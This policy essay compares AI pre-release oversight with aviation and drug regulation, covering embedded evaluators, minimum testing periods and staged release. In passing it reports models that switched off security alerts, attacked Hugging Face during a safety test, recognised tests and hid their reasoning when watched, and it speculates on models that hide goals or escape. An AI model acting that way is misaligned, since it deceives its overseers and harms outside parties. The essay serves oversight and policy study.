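A safety review before launch works best if the product is fairly harmless until then. The older industries never fully met this condition. Three astronauts died in a ground test in 1967, and patients in drug trials can suffer serious side effects. But most people at risk from an unsafe airliner or drug are exposed to it only after a regulator has approved it.

An AI model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that models in internal use might sabotage research or copy themselves off the company's computers, and that tests before release would not catch this. The incidents of 2026 partly supported this warning, because the attacks came from models in training or tests. METR noted that governments require laboratories handling dangerous pathogens to take strong precautions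 long before any product is released, and argued for the same approach to powerful AI.

The decision to use a model internally can matter more than the public release date, which gets most of the attention. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected OpenAI's customers from the model, but a developer can keep using a shelved model internally, with wider access to the company's systems than any customer would have. The public may not know that the model exists. Pressure can also build before internal deployment, because a model that helps write code or design its successor speeds up the company's own work, so delaying its internal use slows down the next model too. According to Hindustan Times, Pachocki says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's 2026 models.

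### Faults that tests may not show

After Starliner's first flight, engineers could identify the missing instruction in its code and the simulation that would have exposed it. Developers often cannot explain an AI model's behaviour this precisely, because nobody programmed that behaviour line by line.

Testing is also difficult because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In a study described in OpenAI's December account, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models but unreliable for predicting how often each would misbehave. More capable models are also better at noticing when a test is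 artificial, so a test that works today may not work on the next generation. Boeing's emulator had a simpler version of this problem, since it differed from Starliner's real controller in the detail that mattered.

Testing can also miss rare faults. If a model passes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million uses a day would produce about 300 failures a day. No aircraft maker could run 10,000 full tests, so AI developers have more evidence in this respect than the older industries ever had. They also need more, because they release one model to so many users at once.

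Investigators of an AI failure often have good records, because an agent leaves a log of its actions and frequently of its reasoning. OpenAI worked out that one agent had switched off security alerts because it had applied a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to the alerts as well. It is harder to learn why training produced a model that reads instructions this way, and whether correcting one case will prevent others. NASA had a similar difficulty with the space shuttle's foam, which it repaired for years without understanding why pieces came off.

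### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

Competition does not always reduce safety. The first company to sell a new kind of drug can earn billions, yet drug companies do not generally race to sell untested medicines. A common explanation is that regulation and liability would make them bear the consequences. A company that skips its trials will not get approval, and patients harmed by its drug can sue.

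Suppose, using invented figures, that another month of testing would cost an AI developer $500 million in lost sales and reduce the chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage by one percentage point. The delay would prevent $1 billion of expected damage, so it would be worthwhile for society. But if the developer had to pay for only a fifth of the damage, waiting would save it an expected $200 million and lose it $500 million in sales. Waiting would make commercial sense only if the developer expected to pay for at least half of the damage. It might never pay that much, since a company cannot pay out more than it has.

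Boeing is the main difficulty for this argument. It needed a certificate and could expect lawsuits after a crash, yet it still weakened the review of the 737 MAX. A company becomes liable only after the harm is done and someone proves fault, and a manager who has persuaded himself that a system is safe does not expect to pay. Regulation failed because the FAA did not know what Boeing knew. Having to prove their case to the FDA before they can sell anything probably restrains the drug makers more than the fear of lawsuits does.

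Neither constraint is settled for AI developers. In 2026, OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and said it would support state laws until then. California's suit may begin to show how much a developer must pay when its models do damage. The drug industry's present rules took decades to develop.

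## Giving someone outside the schedule the power to stop an AI release

After Columbia and the 737 MAX, investigators wanted people with no stake in the launch date to have more say in the decision. At OpenAI and Anthropic, managers who are also responsible for revenue still decide whether to release a model. In the autumn of 2026, both companies began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, ideally with nearly the same access as its employees. They can examine a great deal and publish some of it, but they cannot stop a release.

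### A technical authority for AI models

The technical authority proposed for NASA was a group of engineers with its own budget and the sole power to waive technical requirements. At an AI developer, a similar group would be responsible for the company's safety thresholds and decide whether a model had crossed them. If it had, nobody could train, use or release the model further without the group's consent. The group would need its own budget for computing as well as salaries, because a team that has to ask product managers for computing time can run only the tests those managers are willing to wait for.

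A disagreement over Anthropic's models shows why it matters who controls a threshold. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

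Anthropic's estimate was so uncertain that the true value could have been above or below the threshold, and the people who judged which it was also wanted to keep developing the models. The shuttle manager who lowered the strength requirement for the booster rings to suit the launch schedule had the same conflict of interest. Nobody has shown that Anthropic skewed its estimate for commercial reasons, and the company thought its figure was more likely too high than too low.

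OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group knows the models but can only advise. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, but it relies on others to tell it what is wrong. A technical authority would have both the knowledge and the power to refuse a release, but neither company's published policy creates one.

### Objections that need an answer

NASA's formal dissent procedure lets engineers who disagree with a decision take their objection as far as the Administrator. An AI developer could copy this without waiting for a law. A researcher who thought the tests inadequate would object in writing, and the manager in charge would have to reply in writing before the release. If the two still disagreed, the board's committee would see both documents.

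Existing measures mostly protect the right to speak. In May 2024 OpenAI removed contract clauses that had required employees to remain silent and let the company revoke their stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The developer must update the person who reported a danger on its investigation, but it can release the model in the meantime.

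Boeing employees who act for the FAA have stronger legal protection against interference. AI developers have no such employees because there is no regulator to act for. The nearest equivalents are the people who help outside evaluators.

OpenAI recently fired three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The newsletter thezvi reports that the ostensible reason was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified, but the remaining staff now have to guess how much they can safely tell an evaluator, and cautious employees will share little.

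OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, adds to the difficulty. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule keeps gossip out of a report but makes it hard for an employee to pass on a doubt without the company knowing. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people it has not approved.

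### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw data on training and computing power and results for unreleased models, and they interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

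In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR's researchers treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little thought into them, and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

But outsiders can check little of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, say that evidence had been redacted, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

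Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could worsen the risks METR feared by giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This reason is serious because the study was about what makes AI research faster, but a company could use it to justify hiding almost anything about how its models work.

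A few weeks later, OpenAI published research on its own progress, with richer data than METR's report, according to Mother Jones. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in speed. OpenAI chose what to reveal, so its report can't replace an outside study, but it suggests that a developer can publish more than Anthropic allowed.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them. It could lose that access if it angered a company, so it depends on the developers it assesses, much as NASA's safety staff relied for their funding on the programmes they checked. METR's staff also work in a small field. One co-author declined a job offer from Anthropic during the study, and METR has since changed its rules so that anyone who receives such an offer must withdraw.

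METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model, Claude Opus 4.6, went on sale. The review improved the argument for releasing the model, but it came about three months after the release.

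### What OpenAI's assessors may do

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will check the quality of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

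Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

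Separately from the 11-week study, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

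The terms compare with those for Boeing's authorised employees as follows:

| | Authorised staff at Boeing | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays them | Boeing | METR, which takes no payment for this work | METR and Transluce take no payment |
| Who chooses them | Boeing, with FAA approval of each new member | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI, which also approves individual Transluce staff |
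| Who grants access | Boeing, as their employer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who may publish | They report to Boeing and the FAA | METR, after narrow redactions that it may dispute publicly | The assessors, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Who can stop the product | They can refuse to approve their part, and the FAA can refuse the certificate | Anthropic | OpenAI's management or its board's safety committee |

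Outside evaluators of AI models are more independent than Boeing's staff. They don't work for the AI company or depend on its managers for promotion, and they can tell the public when it withholds something. But the company can release a model despite their objections, whereas a Boeing employee who refuses to sign delays an aircraft, which is why managers pressure these employees.

Control over access also matters more than the table suggests. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has dictated different terms to each group and can withhold information from Apollo, citing security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The newsletter thezvi adds that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Boeing's staff had the equivalent basic task of checking compliance with federal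 rules.

OpenAI has some good reasons for caution. An evaluator's laptop is another target for thieves, and METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. OpenAI can deal with much of this risk by making assessors use OpenAI devices on OpenAI's premises, as Transluce's staff will. But security is not a reason to make assessors get permission to talk to a particular employee.

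Transluce's agreement with OpenAI offers the most promising way for an outsider's finding to delay a release. The group will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and it can take disagreements directly to the committee. Thiokol's engineers had no such way to reach the officials who approved Challenger's launch. However, Transluce may not publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about.

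The timing is the weak point. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and by then OpenAI had already published safety documents for its next model, GPT-6.2. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI also set out a principle that assessors should give it time to fix problems before they publish. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but unless OpenAI also holds back the model during that time, customers may be using it before they can read the findings. A follow-up in early 2027 is supposed to examine how test results affect release decisions.

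### What the law adds

The FAA could take back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing because it had delegated that authority to the company. No government has delegated the approval of AI models to their developers, so none can take it back. A comparable arrangement would start with a legal standard for release. A developer with a good record could certify its own models against that standard, but would lose the privilege if it hid a fault.

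The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, does not give anyone outside the schedule the power to stop a release. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that finds an auditor inconvenient can end the arrangement without penalty. The accord may still have had some effect. ITPro reported that OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also cites it.

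States have begun to require audits by law. Illinois will require them starting in 2028. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification give developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

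A register can help exclude bad auditors. But under private certification, a developer that can choose its certifier will tend to avoid the strict ones, and an easy certificate is even more valuable when it provides a legal defence. Audits also usually check whether a company followed its own rules. If those rules let management release a risky model because a competitor has already done so, the company can pass the audit and still release it.

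The European Commission has the clearest power to intervene. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act (2024), it can request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the European market, withdraw the model or recall it. It can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This resembles the FAA's power to ground an aircraft more than its power to refuse a certificate, because the Commission has to find a reason to act while the model is already on sale. A developer that lost the European market could also still train the model and use it internally.

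Even after the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA at first let the aircraft keep flying, saying it lacked the data to justify grounding it. The Commission could easily be in the same position. It can evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to help, but it needs some sign of trouble to know where to look.

### Whether outsiders know enough

The most practical objection to giving outsiders a veto is that they would not know when to use it. The FAA's thinly staffed Seattle office, for example, missed the redesign of MCAS. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes the same point about METR's team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but large banks get teams of resident examiners, and six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

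The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports him. OpenAI gave two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit two days at its offices, then extended the visit to six days in total. METR reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the results were often wrong or lacked key details. The three investigators had 18 working days on site between them, while METR's four researchers at Anthropic had about 220 if they worked full time.

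More people and time would not solve the whole problem. Boeing's engineers knew facts about MCAS that the FAA did not, so the agency could have learned them by asking the right person. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an advanced AI model might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, considers AI companies' safety claims too vague to verify, so she thinks outsiders should first produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies.

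If she is right, a technical authority with a veto would at first have few firm requirements to enforce. Its members would have to use their judgment and might block harmless models. But a company that goes ahead with a release is also relying on judgment, and its managers gain from the release. The lack of firm requirements is a reason to give the decision to people who don't gain from it, while they work on better requirements.

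Rival companies have some of the missing expertise. OpenAI reports that in the summer of 2025 it and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. But they tested only models already on the market, and neither company is likely to let its main competitor examine an unreleased one. Government testers have less of a conflict of interest. OpenAI works with specialist government institutes in the United States and Britain, under agreements that its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes as voluntary.

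Aviation has another way to combine inside knowledge with outside judgment. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but leaves certifying aircraft to the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA as readily as Boeing, as it did over the 787's batteries. The manufacturer's engineers help with the technical work, but the board's own staff write the findings. The board can demand documents, and courts do not admit its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to obstruct it. A similar board for AI would not have needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate the Hugging Face attack, or had to leave after six days. It would usually investigate only after something had gone wrong, but several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests and killed nobody, so investigators could learn from them before a worse one happened.

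A board of this kind would still miss what nobody reports. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally does not use the reports to punish people. AI researchers could use a similar system to report that someone had cut a test short or switched off a monitor. California's 2025 law already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines those incidents narrowly and puts the duty on the company rather than the engineer who saw what happened.

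The identity of a person who reports a problem would be harder to protect than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly the same model of aircraft, while only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and a manager might be able to work out who wrote a report from its description of an unusual failure. The organisation receiving the reports could combine similar cases or wait some months before publishing them, but other developers would then learn of the fault later.

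## Setting a minimum time for testing AI models

Evaluators need time to examine a model, even if they have full access to it and the power to stop its release. A minimum test period would guarantee that time by setting how long a model must spend in testing before its developer may use or release it. By contrast, the FDA's review clock limits how long reviewers may take.

A deadline for finishing a review protects companies and customers from a slow agency, but a developer in a hurry can still shorten the review by giving access late. Suppose reviewers expect 60 days with a model, but the developer gives them access 20 days late. If they must decide by the original date, they have 40 days left. If the law guarantees them 60 days from the day they get access, they keep all 60 and the release moves back by 20.

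### Existing minimums

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists at least 20 business days for testing as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* documents outside tests of recent models, the longest of which was METR's test of GPT-5. METR got access on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release. It spent three weeks on active testing and shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them.

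In November 2026 Anthropic adopted its own waiting period. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Safety work is exempt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also outlines principles for a law. He suggested a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

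Amodei mainly wants to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models that then do the same. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each model had to wait 14 days before it could help build the next, a company could still build up to 26 generations a year. A 90-day wait would limit it to about four, however fast its research became. The company could keep using its previous model during the wait, so it would lose only the new model's advantage.

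Outsiders have to trust Anthropic to apply its rule fairly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company decides which work counts as safety research. The article makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, because nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. The delay was probably real, since Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But outsiders still can't check the dates.

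### How a legal minimum could work

A law could make the waiting period easier to check by requiring developers to register each version of a model with an outside auditor when they finish training it. The auditor would record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them, and the waiting period would then begin. Until it ended, the developer could use the model only for safety tests, and the auditor would check the company's usage logs. Legislators could start with a 10-day period and lengthen it as models became more dangerous or the tests more demanding.

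The law would have to define which models it covered. If it covered models that "advance the frontier", developers could argue that a new model didn't. Lawmakers have usually set a threshold for the amount of computing used in training, which is easier to verify. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, favours a computing threshold because it spares smaller companies and because governments often learn what a model can do only after it is trained. But computing is only a rough guide to danger. A threshold can cover harmless models, and a developer may be able to make a dangerous model below it by using better methods.

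Safety testing is also hard to separate from development. To find out whether a model can automate AI research, testers have to let it do some, and the results could help build the next model. The auditor could require the developer to keep those results away from its research teams, but this would be difficult if the same engineers did both testing and research.

It is harder to decide when a new version should restart the testing period. If every change restarted it, a developer that found a small fault on day 80 of 90 would have to wait another 90 days to release the corrected model, and might leave the fault in place instead. If changes never restarted it, a developer could register an early version and alter it just before release, much as Boeing strengthened MCAS after reviewers had studied a weaker version. A sensible rule would restart the full period after retraining and require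 a shorter one after a narrow correction. The auditor, rather than the developer, would decide which applied.

A minimum testing time would need an emergency exception for faults in a model already in use. If criminals were exploiting a security flaw, making customers wait 60 days for the fix would do more harm than good. The exception should cover only a version that replaces a more dangerous one, and the developer should have to finish the missed tests after release. Otherwise, companies would have a strong incentive to describe ordinary upgrades as emergency repairs.

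A minimum testing time would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a safety test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the attack to an aircraft on a test flight falling on people who weren't even passengers. The test environment therefore has to be secure before the minimum period starts.

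### Internal use before public release

If the law covered only public release, a developer could use a new model in its own research for months while the public waited. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that this could be worse than no delay.

The argument is that if a model can do AI research by itself and has harmful goals that nobody has noticed, it may pass them on to the more capable model it helps to build. Delaying the second model's release for tests may then be too late, because that model might be able to hide its goals, escape or persuade people to release it. It might also be so useful that its developer would not want to wait. Meanwhile, outsiders would know little about the developer's most powerful models and would have less time to prepare for them.

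The post therefore recommends that companies publicly release any model that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using it in their own research. Anthropic did the reverse with its Mythos model, which it began using internally on 24 February 2026 and kept from general release for about four months.

The post's author acknowledges that early public release could help criminals in the short term and let rival developers use the model for their own research. The author considers the second danger plausibly the biggest drawback. The argument also matters less for models that still need people to direct their research. But it is still a good reason to make the wait before using a model in AI research at least as long as the wait before releasing it publicly. Amodei's proposed period and Anthropic's 14-day rule both apply at this point.

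### What another month of testing finds

Take again a dangerous fault that appears on average once in 20 test days, and compare it with one that appears once in 200:

| Minimum period | Chance of missing the 20-day fault | Chance of missing the 200-day fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 61% | 95% |
| 14 days, as at Anthropic | 50% | 93% |
| 28 days, or 20 business days | 25% | 87% |
| 60 days | 5% | 74% |
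| 90 days | 1% | 64% |

The early days of testing do the most to reduce the chance of missing the more frequent fault. Extending testing from 10 to 28 days cuts that chance by 36 percentage points, while extending it from 60 to 90 days cuts it by only four. Even 90 days of testing would miss the rarer fault about two times in three.

These figures assume one steady stream of tests, but developers can run many copies of a model at once. If ten teams each did as much useful work as the single team in the table, 14 calendar days would provide 140 test days and would almost certainly reveal the 20-day fault. But if all ten ran the same tests, they would find little more than one team would. A legal minimum set only in calendar days would be met in both cases, so the law should also specify what the developer must test.

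Extra testing time does not help if the tests cannot reveal the fault. In 1937, the American company S.E. Massengill checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report proposing an approval system for AI, nobody tested the medicine for toxicity until patients had died. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, which longer checks of the same kind would not have revealed, and it killed more than 100 people.

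AI models can also defeat a test by recognising it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If a model recognises a random half of its tests and hides a fault during those, a fault that would have appeared every 20 days on average appears every 40. A 90-day test period then has an 11% chance of missing the fault, instead of 1%. But if the model always recognises the tests that could expose the fault, and hides it each time, a longer period will not reveal it.

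The developer could also let the time pass without much testing. If it gave testers access only on day 75 of 90, they would have 15 days, about the same as under Anthropic's present rule. Only days when testers have working access to the model should therefore count. Testers also need some of that time for analysis, because the developer can't correct a fault reported on the last day.

### Waiting for a date or for evidence

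The rules OpenAI described in November 2026 require a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before release to customers, but they do not set a number of days for testing. The advantage is that a review can last as long as the evidence requires, whereas a fixed period ends even if the testers have just found something they do not understand.

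But whoever decides whether the evidence is good enough may be under pressure to say yes. A manager can lower a standard in a meeting, as one at NASA did for the shuttle's booster O-rings, but cannot complete a 60-day testing period in 30 days. A fixed period also means that nobody gains from pressing a reviewer to finish early, at least until the period is nearly over.

A rule could require a developer both to wait at least 60 days before release and to have an independent reviewer accept its safety case. The wait would ensure time for testing, and the reviewer could block the release if that time had not been enough.

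Amodei's proposal comes close to this because, according to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the 60 to 90 days. But if the wait ends automatically unless the agency acts, the agency has to justify prolonging it. The old drug law put the same burden of proof on regulators, and Frances Kelsey had to work around it to keep thalidomide off the American market.

Amodei also wants independent safety testing, with government power to block unsafe models. This would strengthen the agency's position if the tests were demanding. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, supports the principles but doubts that risk reports and audits would much affect a company determined to do the minimum.

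### Approval before use

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, wants developers to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe before they release it. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that in October 2026 he compared this to FDA drug approval, which he said takes about $1 billion of work, and called it "the very least we should have for AI". In November he proposed an international body to weigh a model's expected benefits against its possible harms, according to Libnanews' *AI: Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls*.

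Daniel Carpenter (2024), who led several of the studies of FDA deadlines, defines this kind of system as compulsory experiments plus a regulator's veto. He warns that it rests on particular assumptions about products and how much of a company's conduct a regulator can observe. A drug is a specific substance that its maker tests on patients in trials the FDA follows, whereas an AI model can change with each update, and its developer can use it privately without outsiders knowing.

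*Certified Safe* tries to deal with this by starting before the model exists. Its design follows the FAA's certification of new aircraft and would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing:

1. The developer asks for permission to train the model. It describes the model, the timetable, the capabilities it expects and its security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one.
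3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator states how the developer may release it and which safeguards must continue.

Agreeing on the requirements before the results are known makes it harder to weaken them later to meet a launch date. It also lets the regulator do much of its work while the model is still in training. The proposal's biggest gap is its list of requirements. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list, or reliable experiments for every requirement. It also identifies secret internal use of models as a major challenge.

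The report supports its design with the safety record of American airlines, which had two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication in 2024. That record leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. The FAA's process usually works, but a developer could still withhold the information the regulator most needs.

Some heads of AI companies favour parts of this approach. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said the government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led watchdog that would examine the most capable models before release, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. Specifying how such a power would be used is harder than supporting it.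 The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for national rules described how they would override state laws in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the proposal would depend on.

### A clock for an AI regulator

An AI regulator would need a deadline as well as a minimum testing period, or it could hold up a harmless model for years. The FDA's 12-month deadline would be too long. Alan Al-Qareh, an AI analyst quoted in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, says a drug takes about ten years to reach patients, while a model is out of date in about six months.

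If the regulator agreed on the requirements during training, a reasonable window for its decision might be 60 to 120 days after training ended. The FDA's approvals bunch just before its goal dates, and a regulator with only a few days between its minimum and its deadline would rush every decision. If it missed the deadline, the model should remain unreleased, as a drug does today. The regulator would have to explain the delay publicly, which would give it a reason to decide on time.

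The review clock should stop at set points while the developer answers questions, as it does in European drug reviews. Otherwise a developer might benefit from answering slowly. An AI developer can often run a new test within days, so the pauses should be much shorter than those for drugs.

The minimum period would need to be counted differently, because testers can keep working while they wait for an answer. It should include every day they can use the model and exclude days when the developer has cut off their access. A developer that answered promptly and kept the model available could then expect a decision on a predictable date.

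Belfield suggests that a regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before authorising a release. This is sometimes better than approving or refusing the release outright, and it would let the developer work on the regulator's requests instead of arguing. A substantial retraining should, however, restart the minimum period.

### Releasing a model in stages

Tests before release cannot find every fault, because some appear only when many people use a model for real work. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* gives this as a reason for stricter rules early in development. It is also a reason to release models gradually.

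Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 uses. A laboratory that runs 10,000 trials has a 90% chance of missing it. If the developer then releases the model to 1% of its customers, who together use it 10,000 times a day, the fault has a 95% chance of appearing within 30 days and will appear three times on average. If every customer had access, it would appear about 300 times in the same period. The staged release therefore finds the fault with about 1% of the harm of a full release, as long as the developer monitors closely enough to notice three failures in 300,000 uses.

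A limited release also helps with models that recognise when they are being tested, because users give them real tasks. *Joey KL's Shortform* proposes gradual release as an additional safeguard for this reason. Anthropic tried something similar with Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Mythos before the public. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* recommends turning the project into a regular release process and argues that the project gave people early warning of the model's cybersecurity abilities.

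A regulator could therefore accept a shorter minimum testing period from a developer that first released its model to a small group of customers. But a staged release is the wrong way to look for a fault that could cause a catastrophe the first time it appears. It also doesn't help if the developer publishes the model's files for download, because nobody can then withdraw them.

The stages also need firm conditions. Like a drug company after approval, a developer already selling its model has less reason to hurry its remaining studies. It should have to report what it found among the first 1% of customers before offering the model to the next 10%. If the wider release went ahead automatically on a set date, monitoring could become a formality.

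### The cost of waiting

Waiting delays the benefits of a good model along with the harm from a bad one, and the developer also loses customers. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and attract its customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. Anthropic's announcement, for example, came after Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

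A law that covered every American developer would remove most of this disadvantage at home, but it would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if it set American research back by the full 90 days. The loss should be smaller, since developers could keep working with their older models, but the wait would apply to each new generation, so the losses could add up. Amodei wants to protect the lead with controls on the export of advanced chips. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates.

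Smaller companies could suffer more. Al-Qareh expects only the largest developers could afford an approval process like the FDA's, and would prefer to make companies insure themselves against the damage their models do. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the leading developers would write the rules and shut out competitors. A high computing threshold would address much of this, because few small companies can afford to train the most capable models, but large developers could still influence the rules that apply to them.

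Without a law, developers can still face delays, and those delays are less predictable. In June 2026 the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Anthropic could not plan for this delay, which was longer than the wait it later imposed on itself.
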